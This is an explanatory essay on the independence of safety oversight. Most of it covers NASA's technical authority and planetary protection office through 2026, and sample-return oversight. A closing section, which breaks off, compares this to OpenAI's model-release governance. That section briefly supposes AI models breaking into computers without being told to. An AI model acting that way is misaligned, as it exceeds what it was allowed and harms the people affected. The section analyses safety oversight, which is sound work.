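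The managers responsible for the launch schedule also controlled the technical requirements that could delay it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended making an independent engineering authority responsible for those requirements and all waivers of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

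Investigators of the 1986 Challenger disaster criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much better system, but concluded that the shuttle's safety culture was struggling to hold together what remained of a once robust programme.

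Spaceflight Now reproduced the board's list of the new authority's minimum duties, which included:

- maintaining the technical standards and being the only body that could waive them
- running the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards
- deciding which events counted as anomalies
- verifying independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The shuttle's managers had in effect used their power to decide what counted as an anomaly to treat foam strikes as routine. The board also wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and to give it no responsibility for schedule or cost.

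### How technical authority works

NASA first placed the authority in the Chief Engineer's office. A task group reviewing NASA's preparations to resume shuttle flights found, in a report published by SpaceRef, that this had taken technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. NASA later extended the arrangement to its other programmes and divided the authority among the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Each has representatives at the field centres and on individual projects.

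Suppose a NASA rule requires two seals on a container, and a project wants to fly with one because the second is late. The project manager cannot waive the rule himself. He has to ask the relevant technical authority, who does not report to him and will not be blamed for a late launch.

If the technical authority refuses, the manager can wait for the seal or contest the refusal through NASA's formal dissent process. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then present the case together to the next level of management. If that does not settle the dispute, either side can appeal to a higher level and eventually to the Administrator. The manager may continue work in the meantime at the project's risk, provided that more senior officials know.

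Technical authority is therefore weaker than a veto. NASA explained in its May 2017 briefing that the project manager remains responsible for the mission's safe conduct and success. The arrangement mainly stops a manager from settling a safety question alone and forces a more senior official to take responsibility for overruling the specialists. Both lines of management still report up to the Administrator, who must answer to the White House and Congress for delayed missions.

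### What the officer gained in 2017

Thomas Zurbuchen, who then ran NASA's Science Mission Directorate (SMD), asked for the review that led to the move. He wanted NASA's chief scientist to consider whether the post was in the right place for the agency's future plans and whether its duties could be made more efficient and effective. The review team drew on the science, engineering and safety offices and on an expert in planetary protection.

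The team argued that the officer's work already resembled technical authority, because the officer categorised missions, gave projects their requirements and verified that the projects had met them. According to the briefing, any of the three technical authorities could have housed the post. The team chose the safety office because it already handled similar matters, such as orbital debris. The team expected the move to strengthen the role, make it more visible and bring it under established procedures, including the one for dissent. Officials also said the move would add engineering rigour, according to Scientific American's *As Space Becomes a Busy Place, NASA Bolsters Its Planet-Contamination Police*.

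To his credit, Zurbuchen was proposing to give up control of an office that could delay his own missions. His directorate also stood to gain, since its engineers had just spent three years arguing with the officer over Mars 2020 and wanted to receive requirements in writing and on time.

The post did not get everything the Columbia board had recommended for a technical authority. The table compares those recommendations with the plan in the 2017 briefing and the rules NASA adopted in 2021.

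| | Columbia board's recommendation | The planetary protection officer after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Outside the programme under review | To the safety chief, who advises the Administrator |
| Money | Directly from headquarters | From the safety office in the 2017 plan; the 2021 rules have mission directorates provide resources for oversight |
| Standards | The authority maintains them | The officer develops them, drawing on COSPAR and other expert advice |
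| Waivers | Only the authority can grant them | In the 2017 plan, the safety chief decides, in consultation with the Administrator |
| Launch | The authority verifies readiness independently | The officer verifies compliance; in the 2017 plan, the officer certifies it to the safety chief |

The officer's largest gain was a superior who had no missions to deliver and could argue the officer's case as an equal of the head of SMD. But most of the formal power belonged to that superior, the safety chief, whom the officer advised. Under the earlier directive, the officer had certified launches to both the Administrator and the head of SMD, while the 2017 plan mentioned certification only to the safety chief. If the chief did not want an argument, the officer would have found it harder to reach the Administrator.

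The officer also still depends partly on NASA's directorates for money, because they must provide the resources for oversight. This may only make missions pay for the inspections they cause, as nuclear companies do through fees to their regulator. However, Congress sets the terms of those fees, while a directorate that wanted less oversight could bargain over the amount inside NASA.

The review recommended separating research from regulation, and the Science Mission Directorate (SMD) kept the research. According to NASA's 2019 reply to the National Academies, a new programme officer in SMD's planetary science division supported the research and worked with the planetary protection officer on the call for proposals. NASA made five awards in the 2017 round, worth $2,176,640 over their lifetime, and expected to make three worth $1.5 million in the next. SMD therefore still paid for studies that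 the planetary protection officer needed to set requirements for SMD's missions.

### A new officer and a new tone

In the spring of 2017, Catharine Conley was still leading the "red team" assigned to check a new draft of the rules, including whether it met NASA's treaty obligations. NASA then advertised the post of planetary protection officer, and Lisa Pratt, an astrobiologist from Indiana University, took over in February 2018.

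Pratt told an advisory committee that month that the move's main effect was a chance to "refocus on facilitation of missions", SpaceNews reported. She wanted her office to help missions comply and did not want it to look like "some kind of sheriff's department". In The Space Review's *A new era of planetary protection*, she estimated it would take about two years to work out how planetary protection would fit into the safety office.

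There were reasons to worry about putting planetary protection in a safety office. Safety engineers mostly compare hardware with limits established by testing. They can load a bolt until it breaks, but they cannot test whether a bacterium would grow on Mars by putting one there. An engineering office needs a number for its requirements, and people may then forget how uncertain the biology behind it was. An office that sees its job as helping missions fly may also be reluctant to stop one from launching.

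Biologists who had followed the subject nonetheless welcomed the move. John Rummel, Conley's predecessor, told Scientific American that it was a good one, given the growing number of missions concerned with life and the plans to send people to Mars. Dirk Schulze-Makuch, an astrobiologist who had criticised the rules as potentially too strict, hoped Pratt would not put up "unreasonable hurdles".

Pratt did not seem lenient in her first months. Before the Mars lander InSight launched, she had her staff closely monitor the spacecraft's cleanliness. She said NASA had been "a little asleep at the switch" in letting the rocket's operators control the environment around a clean spacecraft shortly before launch.

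### Outside experts and the end of the standing committee

Pratt used outside experts to settle two of the disputes she had inherited. One concerned the Mars 2020 engineers' airflow models. In May 2018 five experts reviewed the barrier meant to keep particles out of the rover's sample tubes. They largely sided with the engineers, judging that the barrier had been modelled appropriately, but they also recommended testing it experimentally, which gave some support to Conley's view that modelling was not enough. The project began new tests in air instead of water.

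The other dispute concerned Europa Clipper's contamination risk. Fourteen outside experts met in November 2018 to revise the calculation. Conley had required the mission to protect Europa forever, but NASA shortened the period to 1,000 years, as the National Academies and later an international forum had recommended. The revised risk estimate met the 1-in-10,000 limit, and headquarters approved the mission's plan. The 1,000-year period had good scientific support, but it was also what the project wanted.

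NASA cited both cases to the National Academies as examples of resolving technical conflicts openly. But NASA chose the experts each time, and the panels could not take up other questions on their own initiative. The Academies had asked NASA to re-establish a standing committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires advisory committees to have a charter, a balanced membership and generally open meetings. NASA replied that "it remains to be determined" whether such a committee would be the most effective mechanism.

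NASA had also moved its seat on COSPAR's planetary protection panel from the officer to the chief scientist, saying this would involve the whole agency in decisions about international policy. It probably did, but the person who enforced the rules at NASA no longer formally represented NASA on the panel where scientists and agencies negotiated them.

### The 2019 review board

In 2019, two years after SMD gave up the planetary protection officer, Zurbuchen, the head of SMD, organised an independent board to review the officer's rules, with members from companies, research institutes and universities. Its chairman was Alan Stern, a planetary scientist who had once held Zurbuchen's job and was still leading New Horizons, the mission that had flown past Pluto in 2015. The board was independent of the planetary protection office, but less clearly independent of the missions, because Zurbuchen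 had chosen its members and put the leader of an active NASA science mission in charge.

Zurbuchen's reasons were defensible. The request quoted in the National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) referred to concerns that the guidelines had become outdated as private companies grew interested in Mars. Pratt said that when SpaceX launched a Tesla car into an orbit reaching beyond that of Mars in February 2018, NASA supported the launch but had no planetary protection plan for it. The board's findings were also not final, because NASA asked the Academies to review them.

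In October 2019, Stern's board recommended relaxing the rules for most of the Moon and parts of Mars. In July 2020, Administrator Jim Bridenstine issued two interim directives, which the National Academies describe as temporary changes to NASA's policies or requirements. SpaceNews reported that one moved most of the Moon into a category with no planetary protection requirements, with exceptions that included the polar regions, where there is water ice. The other dealt with human missions to Mars, and NASA later cancelled it.

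The lunar change was reasonable, since few scientists expect Earth microbes to grow on most of the Moon's surface. It also shows that an Administrator could still change the standard directly after the officer moved to the safety office.

### The rules of 2021

In 2019, NASA told the Academies that its requirements were hard to read because they mixed people's duties with technical standards. It separated the two in an overhaul described in a NASA handbook, which the journalist Keith Cowing reproduced in *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (2026). The new procedural requirements, which took effect in September 2021, assign the duties, and a companion technical standard covers the methods.

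The new requirements addressed a weakness exposed by Curiosity's drill bits, which was that the officer could not inspect events that nobody reported. Under the 2021 rules, each project's safety representative advocates for planetary protection and works with the project to identify events that the officer may need to investigate. The representative is close enough to the work to notice an opened box and belongs to the safety chief's line of authority. This seems more dependable than relying on a project manager to remember to inform the officer.

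Other parts of the rules gave the officer less independence. NASA wrote that the safety chief had "designated the PPO to oversee this office in consultation with" the heads of the mission directorates. This could mean that those heads had a say in who became the officer or in how the officer ran the office. Either way, people responsible for missions had formal input into the office that checked them.

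The officer reviews a mission's proposed category "for concurrence", meaning the project needs the officer's agreement. A refusal would begin a dispute that more senior people could settle against the officer. The rules also direct NASA to balance scientific discovery, exploration, commercial activity and safety in decisions about risk, a provision that a project manager could cite as easily as the officer could.

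### One person as associate administrator and chief engineer

On 22 May 2026 Administrator Jared Isaacman announced a reorganisation of NASA that reduced the mission directorates from five to three and had them report directly to him. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator and NASA's most senior civil servant, would also become chief engineer, and the directors of the field centres would continue to report to him. NASA (2026) said the combined post would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions", and that the directorates would be able to use resources faster and more efficiently.

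The merger conflicts with the Columbia board's recommendation, because an associate administrator is responsible for getting the whole agency's work done. Under NASA's longstanding project rules, the associate administrator also decides whether the agency's largest projects can move from one phase to the next. If Kshatriya keeps that role, he might have to rule on a dispute between a project and the chief engineer while also serving as chief engineer. Engineers who disagreed with him would have one fewer senior official to appeal to.

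The reorganisation also separated some responsibilities. The directorates no longer report to Kshatriya, so as chief engineer he does not supervise the people who run the missions. He would have done so if he had taken the second post without that change in reporting. Scott Pace, a former NASA official who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, said the plan as a whole "looks reasonable and reflects many past lessons learned and best practices", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

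NASA did not announce any change to the safety office, so the planetary protection officer's reporting line probably did not change. The effects on the officer are indirect. Under the 2021 rules, the safety chief consults the chief engineer about how to contain samples that might be hazardous, and that advice would now come from someone who also manages the centres that build NASA's spacecraft.

The more important change for the officer is that the Administrator now manages the science missions directly. If the safety chief and the head of SMD disagree about contamination, he is the first person with authority over both of them. His position resembles that of the head of SMD before 2017. The Administrator always had the last word, but there used to be an associate administrator between him and the missions. He may judge such a dispute fairly, and he has more reason than a directorate head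 to care about NASA's reputation and treaty obligations, but he also has a stronger personal interest than before in the mission's schedule.

### Isaacman's September directive

Four months later Isaacman used his authority over the contamination standard itself. In a directive that Cowing (2026) published on 29 September as *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, he ordered NASA to return immediately to a probability-based limit of at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of harmful contamination per mission. Missions actively searching for life in target regions would keep their existing requirements.

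The directive also told the planetary protection officer, Nick Benardini, to lead a review of NASA's requirements for every solar system body it explores. He was to consult SMD and deliver recommendations by December 2026. NASA would therefore change its baseline before receiving his recommendations.

Isaacman may not have overruled anyone. A month before the directive, the safety office and SMD were already recruiting experts to examine a probabilistic approach to Mars, and Benardini, one of the two people receiving applications, may well have favoured the change. Even so, the Administrator controls the standard, since he could adopt a new baseline without waiting for the officer's review.

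Isaacman then wrote, "Our objective is to further reduce this threshold," depending on the science, data on spacecraft reliability and NASA's goals. He seems to have meant reducing the burden on missions, because the directive's stated purpose is to move away from "procedure-heavy" rules so that NASA can explore faster. The word "further" also fits that reading, since it implies that restoring the probability limit was already a reduction. Taken literally, though, the sentence would make the rule stricter, for example by lowering the permitted chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

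The ambiguity affects the officer's independence as well as the missions. An officer who must find the right limit can recommend a stricter one, a looser one or no change. If the Administrator has already announced which way the limit should move, the officer would have to contradict him to recommend anything else.

### The case that the old rules were outdated

NASA had said for years that the rules needed revision. In 2019 it told the Academies that it had added requirements for 30 years while removing few or none, and that the requirements had not kept pace with advances in genetics. The basic cleanliness test for a Mars lander still counts spores that grow in a dish, which misses most living microbes.

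The spore limits also grew out of a probability calculation. According to a NASA white paper, the agency historically worked out how clean a spacecraft had to be from an acceptable limit on contamination, and the Viking missions of the 1970s established the methods of counting microbes still used for robotic missions to Mars. A fixed limit is easy to check. But it takes little account of whether a particular spacecraft is likely to crash, or whether its microbes are sealed inside a component they could hardly escape, so engineers may spend months cleaning a part that poses almost no risk.

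These are good reasons to reconsider the counts, but weaker reasons to restore the 1 in 10,000 limit before the review has finished. Isaacman wrote that this limit was "simply based on" what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. If so, it has no better scientific basis than the spore counts, and NASA could have waited three months for the officer's advice on whether to use it.

A probability limit also makes it harder to check whether a mission has complied. For example, a lander might carry the 300,000 spores that COSPAR's existing limit allows. If, to use invented figures, 1 spore in 1,000 escapes from the hardware, 1 in 1,000 of those reaches a place with water, and 1 in 10,000 of those grows there, the chance of contamination is about 3 in 100,000, and the mission passes. If 1 in 1,000 grows instead, the chance is about 3 in 10,000, and the same spacecraft is at three times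 the limit.

If the officer doubts a spore count, a technician can repeat it, but nobody can directly measure how often an Earth microbe would grow in Martian soil. The people who choose such probabilities can therefore decide whether a mission complies. The Europa Clipper project struggled with its calculation until a change of officer and new assumptions allowed it to pass.

Isaacman's directive set a numerical limit on each mission's contamination risk but did not fix the period over which NASA adds up that risk for Mars. He noted that the rules had come to protect a planet for 50 years from each launch, and that the original 50-year period was ending. If the officer recommends a shorter period, a mission could meet the same limit with less cleaning, because there would be less time for contamination to occur.

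### Who chooses the numbers for Mars

NASA gave much of this work to a temporary expert group called M-FORCE. Cowing (2026) published the call for members on 29 August in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*. The group would reassess the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars. It would cover orbiters and the landers that are not looking for life, so its findings could inform only part of the wider review Isaacman ordered.

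The call was public, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply. Candidates had two weeks, until 11 September, to send a one-page summary of their experience to Benardini and David J. Smith, a NASA programme scientist. The short deadline probably favoured people who already followed the field. NASA offered an honorarium to outside members and expected the work to take from September to November.

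The M-FORCE tiger team met in October at the NASA Safety Center in Cleveland (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*). Five of the eight outside participants were researchers from American universities, including David Fidler, an emeritus professor of law at Indiana University. The others were from the Southwest Research Institute and Pioneer Labs, along with an independent consultant who had previously worked for NASA. Their expertise covered microbes, extreme environments, the atmosphere of Mars and the law, a wider range than a planetary protection office with a few staff could provide.

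All eight members of the group's steering committee worked for NASA, one at headquarters and seven at four field centres. Benardini, his colleague Erin Lalime and six other headquarters staff supported the group. The group would give its findings to the Administrator, and NASA would release them to other scientists "once approved". NASA had promised in August to publish the final report, so outsiders should eventually be able to examine the numbers, but possibly after NASA had begun using them.

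The experts would not necessarily give NASA the answer it wanted. Most had careers outside the agency and reputations to protect, and publishing the calculation would let critics change an assumption and see how the result changed. A standing advisory committee would still have been a stronger check, because it could have revisited the subject after the first missions under the new limit and raised questions NASA had not asked. By late October, M-FORCE had met but not reported, and the officer's recommendations were not due until December.

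### How independent COSPAR's panel is

COSPAR was moving toward a similar policy. On 29 September its planetary protection panel endorsed an update to the rules for Mars (Cowing 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). The update would add a probability calculation as a second way for a mission to comply, with the same limit of 1 in 10,000. COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve it.

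The two policies differ in ways that matter for control:

| | Isaacman's directive | COSPAR's proposed update |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the probability limit | NASA's baseline while the review proceeds | An option alongside the existing fixed requirements |
| Period for Mars | Not fixed | 50 years |
| Process before the change | Immediate, with recommendations to follow | A year of consultation, then panel endorsement and Bureau approval |

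The panel had consulted for a year before Isaacman issued his directive, so it was not simply following his order. It may have reached a similar conclusion because the scientific case was good. But NASA takes part in the panel's work, and agencies nominate more than half of its members. No single agency can control the panel. However, most agencies that want to land on Mars would like cheaper and more flexible rules, and their nominees might easily agree on that.

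In January 2019, the panel considered a mission that Japan's space agency was planning, to bring back samples from Phobos, a moon of Mars. The agency wanted the panel to treat the samples as needing no special containment on Earth. Pratt had said in 2018 that many independent experts worried that meteorite impacts might have thrown Martian organisms onto Phobos. The panel heard the Japanese agency's study and a separate one involving the National Academies and the European Space Agency, held open and closed sessions, and recommended what Japan had wanted. The outcome shows how close the panel is to the agencies it advises, but it does not show that the Japanese agency pressured anyone, because the separate study gave the panel a basis for its decision other than the applicant's own evidence.

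In 2019, one of the two vice-chairs of COSPAR's panel was ESA's planetary protection officer. NASA did not expect this to cause an "imbalance of influence". Under the panel's current terms, agency representatives cannot hold those posts.

Even a fully independent panel could not make NASA follow its advice. Isaacman told the officer to engage with COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines", while preserving NASA's aims. If the review leads NASA to choose a looser limit or a shorter period than COSPAR's, Benardini could raise the difference with the safety chief, and the safety chief could take it to the Administrator who ordered the review.

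## Who would oversee samples returned from Mars

The September 2026 directive that Cowing published does not mention returned samples, and no committee of outside agencies appears to have taken over the ICBC's work on them. Mars is a more serious case than the Moon. By 1969 most scientists thought the Moon was sterile, but Mars once had rivers and lakes and could still shelter microbes underground. In 1997, 2002 and 2009, the National Academies advised NASA on how to oversee Martian samples, and their advice changed over that time.

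### What the Academies recommended

*Mars Sample Return* (1997), from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, proposed a panel much like the ICBC. The council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) endorsed that panel and added a second committee. In 2009 the Academies' *Sample-Receiving Facility and Program Oversight* rejected the panel and assigned most of its work to bodies inside NASA.

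| | 1997 | 2002 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | A panel from government and scientific bodies | The same panel, plus a committee of senior biologists and geochemists | NASA's planetary protection officer and subcommittee, plus an independent committee for the laboratory |
| When to start | Panel in place at least three years before launch | Committee formed at the earliest planning stage; work on the laboratory begun seven years before samples arrive | Laboratory planned from the earliest stage and fully working two years before samples arrive |
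| Who certifies compliance | An office inside NASA, at a distance from the mission | No office named; NASA would control the laboratory | The officer and the subcommittee, at every stage |

The 1997 panel would have had uncertain powers. The National Research Council formally recommended that it coordinate the agencies' regulatory duties and advise NASA. Elsewhere in the report, the Council expected the panel to approve the tests for deciding whether samples were hazardous, and to share responsibility with the laboratory's scientists for the rules on distributing them. The ICBC's powers had been similarly unclear.

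The second committee proposed in 2002 would argue for getting as much science as possible from the samples. It was modelled on Apollo's Lunar Sample Analysis Planning Team, a group of mostly physical scientists who pushed NASA to release the rocks to researchers. In the National Research Council's account, the ICBC's job was to tighten restrictions on the samples and the scientists' job was to loosen them. The Martian version would include more biologists and take planetary protection more seriously than the Apollo team had. Most of its members would come from outside NASA. It would report either to the head of space science or to the director of the NASA centre that handled the samples, and both would have had reasons to want an early release.

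In 2009 the Academies changed their mind about the 1997 panel. They thought it inappropriate because NASA's advisory structure already created conflicts between planetary protection and the missions. Their alternative was also inside NASA, but it would move the officer and the subcommittee to a level where neither depended on the science programme. They also said NASA would need continuing advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and biosecurity agencies, much as it had from the ICBC. At the time, other agencies gave that advice through their representatives on the subcommittee.

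The National Academies meant its 2009 advice to replace its 1997 advice, but NASA has followed only part of it. The officer moved out of the science directorate in 2017, but the subcommittee, the part of the plan that gave other agencies a regular voice, held its last listed meeting in 2016.

### Which Apollo failures they had in mind

The 1997 report blamed programme managers for repeatedly overriding quarantine measures to keep to the schedule and to make the crew safer and more comfortable. The 2009 report similarly criticised planners for overruling or ignoring planetary protection. Both concluded that the people who certify a mission should not also run it.

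The laboratory's final rehearsal in June 1969 supports that conclusion. According to the National Academies, a senior manager from the Manned Spacecraft Center (MSC) replaced the laboratory's director for the occasion. Technical staff found the rehearsal as unsatisfactory as the March rehearsal, but the manager pronounced it a success and certified the laboratory as ready. Someone outside MSC would have had less reason to certify it.

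The 2002 report, the harshest, judged the quarantine a failure and concluded that any lethal lunar organisms would have infected the Earth in the Pacific Ocean and in Houston. It said Kennedy's deadline had forced the ICBC to accept "halfway measures". It also blamed poor morale. Many of the laboratory's scientists and technicians were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew that the crew had already opened the capsule at sea, so they saw little point in guarding the rocks, and many breaches went unreported. When a glove was cut during work on the Apollo 12 samples in December 1969, eleven people went into quarantine, but others who had been exposed left before the guards arrived.

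An independent committee could not have fixed this by itself, because it would have learned of a breach only if the staff reported it. Staff are more likely to report a breach, such as a torn glove, if they believe in the rules. The 2002 report proposed a quarantine plan without obvious gaps, explained to everyone who had to follow it.

### Who would decide on release

None of the three reports gave an outside agency a veto over the release of samples. Under the 1997 plan, the decision would depend on test results and a scientific committee's advice. The 2002 report would let NASA release sterilised portions of a sample while scientists disagreed about whether it showed signs of life. If the evidence of life was unmistakable, nothing should be released until a panel of biologists had met to reconsider the plan, according to an Academies statement carried by SpaceNews.

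The National Research Council also proposed in 2002 that the review before launch should cover the quarantine laboratory, and that the launch date should depend on the laboratory's progress. This may be the most useful idea in the three reports. The ICBC had certified the Apollo laboratory so close to the Apollo 11 launch that it could not easily have refused. Under the 2002 plan, an unfinished laboratory would have been a reason to delay a launch, just as a faulty engine would. NASA would still have run the review, so it could have accepted a laboratory that an outsider would have rejected.

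### What the law provides now

President Carter's 1977 directive on large-scale experiments, PD/NSC-25, replaced the Kennedy memorandum that had covered Apollo. It requires an agency to take such an experiment to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy first if the agency could reasonably expect people to raise fears of environmental harm, even if it is confident those fears are unfounded. Returning samples from Mars almost certainly qualifies.

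The White House could therefore refuse to let NASA bring samples back. But the directive does not create a committee of health and agriculture officials, and NASA would supply much of the evidence for the decision. In 2018 the Academies urged the White House to revise or replace the directive's provisions for involving other agencies. NASA replied the next year that it had begun talks with the science office and other departments about regulating the samples' return and their transport from the landing site to the laboratory.

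In December 2020 the White House published a National Strategy for Planetary Protection, which called for a "Restricted Return Program" to protect the Earth from anything harmful in returned material. The strategy did not set up a body that could refuse a landing. The White House can use a strategy to direct agencies to work out their roles, but not to give them new legal powers.

The health department still has the quarantine power that worried NASA in the 1960s. Under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, it can make rules to keep communicable diseases out of the country, including by inspecting, disinfecting and destroying contaminated articles. However, the section refers to diseases arriving from "foreign countries", so it may not cover samples from Mars. Apollo crews resembled ordinary travellers because they came home by ship from international waters, unlike a robotic capsule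 falling straight into the Utah desert, where NASA had planned to land one.

The Supreme Court also read section 361 narrowly in 2021, when it blocked the CDC's pandemic ban on evictions. Impounding a leaking capsule is much closer than an eviction ban to the measures the law lists, so the health department would probably have a better case.

The Department of Agriculture may have a clearer claim. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 defines importing as moving something into the territory of the United States, without requiring that it come from another country. The department can seize or destroy an article that it has reason to believe carries a plant pest, but it would be hard to show such a reason for a sealed, untested tube of Martian dust.

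Both departments' powers apply mainly when something has arrived or is about to, and neither has a clear power to turn back a NASA spacecraft. NASA no longer has a quarantine rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse a landing by a private company, but it does not license NASA's own missions. In September 2023, in a case that did not involve biology, it denied Varda Space Industries permission to land a capsule in Utah, and the capsule stayed in orbit until February 2024.

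### Forming a committee early or late

The ICBC's history offers a comparison, because the committee was formed early in the laboratory's development but late in the capsule's. NASA set up the committee in early 1966, and construction of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory began that August. According to the National Academies, the committee and a group of outside scientists set the laboratory's requirements and reviewed its design in the months between. The resulting building was designed around quarantine, although it did not always work well.

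The capsule had been under contract since 1961. NASA originally planned to lift it onto an aircraft carrier, attach it to a containment unit and open it there. In October 1966, planners found that no carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside. When the committee again raised the problem of lunar dust in the cabin in 1968, MSC was committed to its mission plan and could do little to change it. MSC also studied a filter for the air the capsule would vent during descent, but rejected it because, at 30 pounds, it was too heavy. Engineers could have allowed for that weight much more easily in 1962.

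Crew safety was another difference besides timing. Changes to the laboratory cost money, while some changes to the recovery might have drowned the crew. A robotic mission to Mars would have no crew to endanger, but a committee brought in late would still have trouble changing the hardware.

The 1997 report's position, as the National Academies summarised it, was that a mission unable to verify containment must sterilise the samples or not return them. To follow that rule when a seal may have leaked on the way home, the spacecraft needs a way to check the seal and perhaps a way to heat the container. A path that misses the Earth unless controllers order a final manoeuvre also helps, because they can then prevent the landing by doing nothing. Engineers have to design these features before launch, so a committee formed afterwards would have to accept whatever they had built or ask NASA to abandon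 the mission.

By that standard, the three years' notice recommended in 1997 was probably too short, since engineers have usually settled a planetary spacecraft's main design by then. It also left little time to prepare the laboratory. The 2009 report cited estimates that a laboratory would take 7 to 10 years from planning to operation, plus 5 or 6 years to develop the equipment for handling samples safely. It also noted that new laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens often need several years after completion before they can work at full containment.

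Starting oversight early reduces its independence, because people who help choose a seal may find it harder to admit, eight years later, that the seal is inadequate. The 2002 plan partly addressed this by having its committee of scientists help design the spacecraft while a separate panel handled regulation. An early committee may also end up with nothing to oversee.

### Where the American programme stands

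That would have happened to any committee formed for the mission NASA was planning with the European Space Agency. In January 2026 Congress agreed on a spending package that "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program". David (2026), in *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project*, reported that Congress instead told NASA to fund technology for future Mars missions. Jack Kiraly of the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, pointed out that this left room for a later attempt to return samples. President Trump had signed NASA's budget into law by early February, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026).

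Cowing (2026) noted in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting* that by October NASA had not revealed any plan for another attempt. The rover Perseverance is still on Mars with the samples it has collected. A committee formed now could influence the return spacecraft, the capsule and the laboratory, but not the tubes that already hold the samples. Perseverance launched in July 2020, so if its mission counts as the first leg of a sample return, the 1997 advice called for a panel by July 2017. At that time the administration had not committed to a mission to bring the samples back.

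### Who would approve China's samples

China may be the first country that has to decide who oversees samples returned from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in late 2028 and return samples around 2031. On the Academies' timetables, work on the laboratory for such a mission should have begun by about 2024, and an oversight panel should have been in place by late 2025.

The China National Space Administration (CNSA) runs the mission. Chinese scientists working on it have said they will follow COSPAR's policy and test the samples in a special laboratory near Hefei, in eastern China. But COSPAR leaves certification to national authorities, and it is not clear which Chinese body would approve release or whether that body would be separate from CNSA.

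China has possible outside regulators, including its General Administration of Customs, which handles quarantine at the border and does not answer to CNSA. China would have a check that the United States currently lacks if customs or health officials had to agree before samples left the laboratory. CNSA would be judging the safety of samples from its own mission if it could approve their release alone.

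American officials would have little say over samples that China brought back from Mars. Victoria Hamilton, who chairs a group of scientists that advises NASA on Mars, has said that American researchers are not allowed to collaborate scientifically with China. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, so NASA's planetary protection officer would probably have to rely on whatever test results China chose to publish.

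## Safety teams inside AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a problem similar to NASA's. Their models might do serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into another company's computers without being told to, and their own employees judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published rules for judging these risks, and both stopped some of their own work in 2026.

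### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

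A decision to release a model has five steps:

1. Staff test the model, using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. Staff report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
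4. The SAG recommends release, more evaluation or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, so leaders could decline to reappoint someone who had argued against a profitable release. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so one appointee can determine its advice. OpenAI also states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", which means the chief executive may go ahead without waiting for the group's advice. A NASA project, by contrast, needs either the planetary protection officer's agreement to its category or a ruling from someone more senior.

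The SAG's access to evidence is greater than its power over decisions. It can order more tests and consult outside experts. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, and this makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly. But OpenAI's own staff write the reports the group relies on, and outside evaluators test a model only when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and can find a suitable evaluator.

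A safety team also needs resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Later that year, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed the team among those that would help assess risks. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups.

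### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of its board in the same month. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Altman was one of its first members but left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the full board can reverse a decision.

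The committee gained firmer powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object only after obtaining a series of concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 of them. Several affect the SSC:

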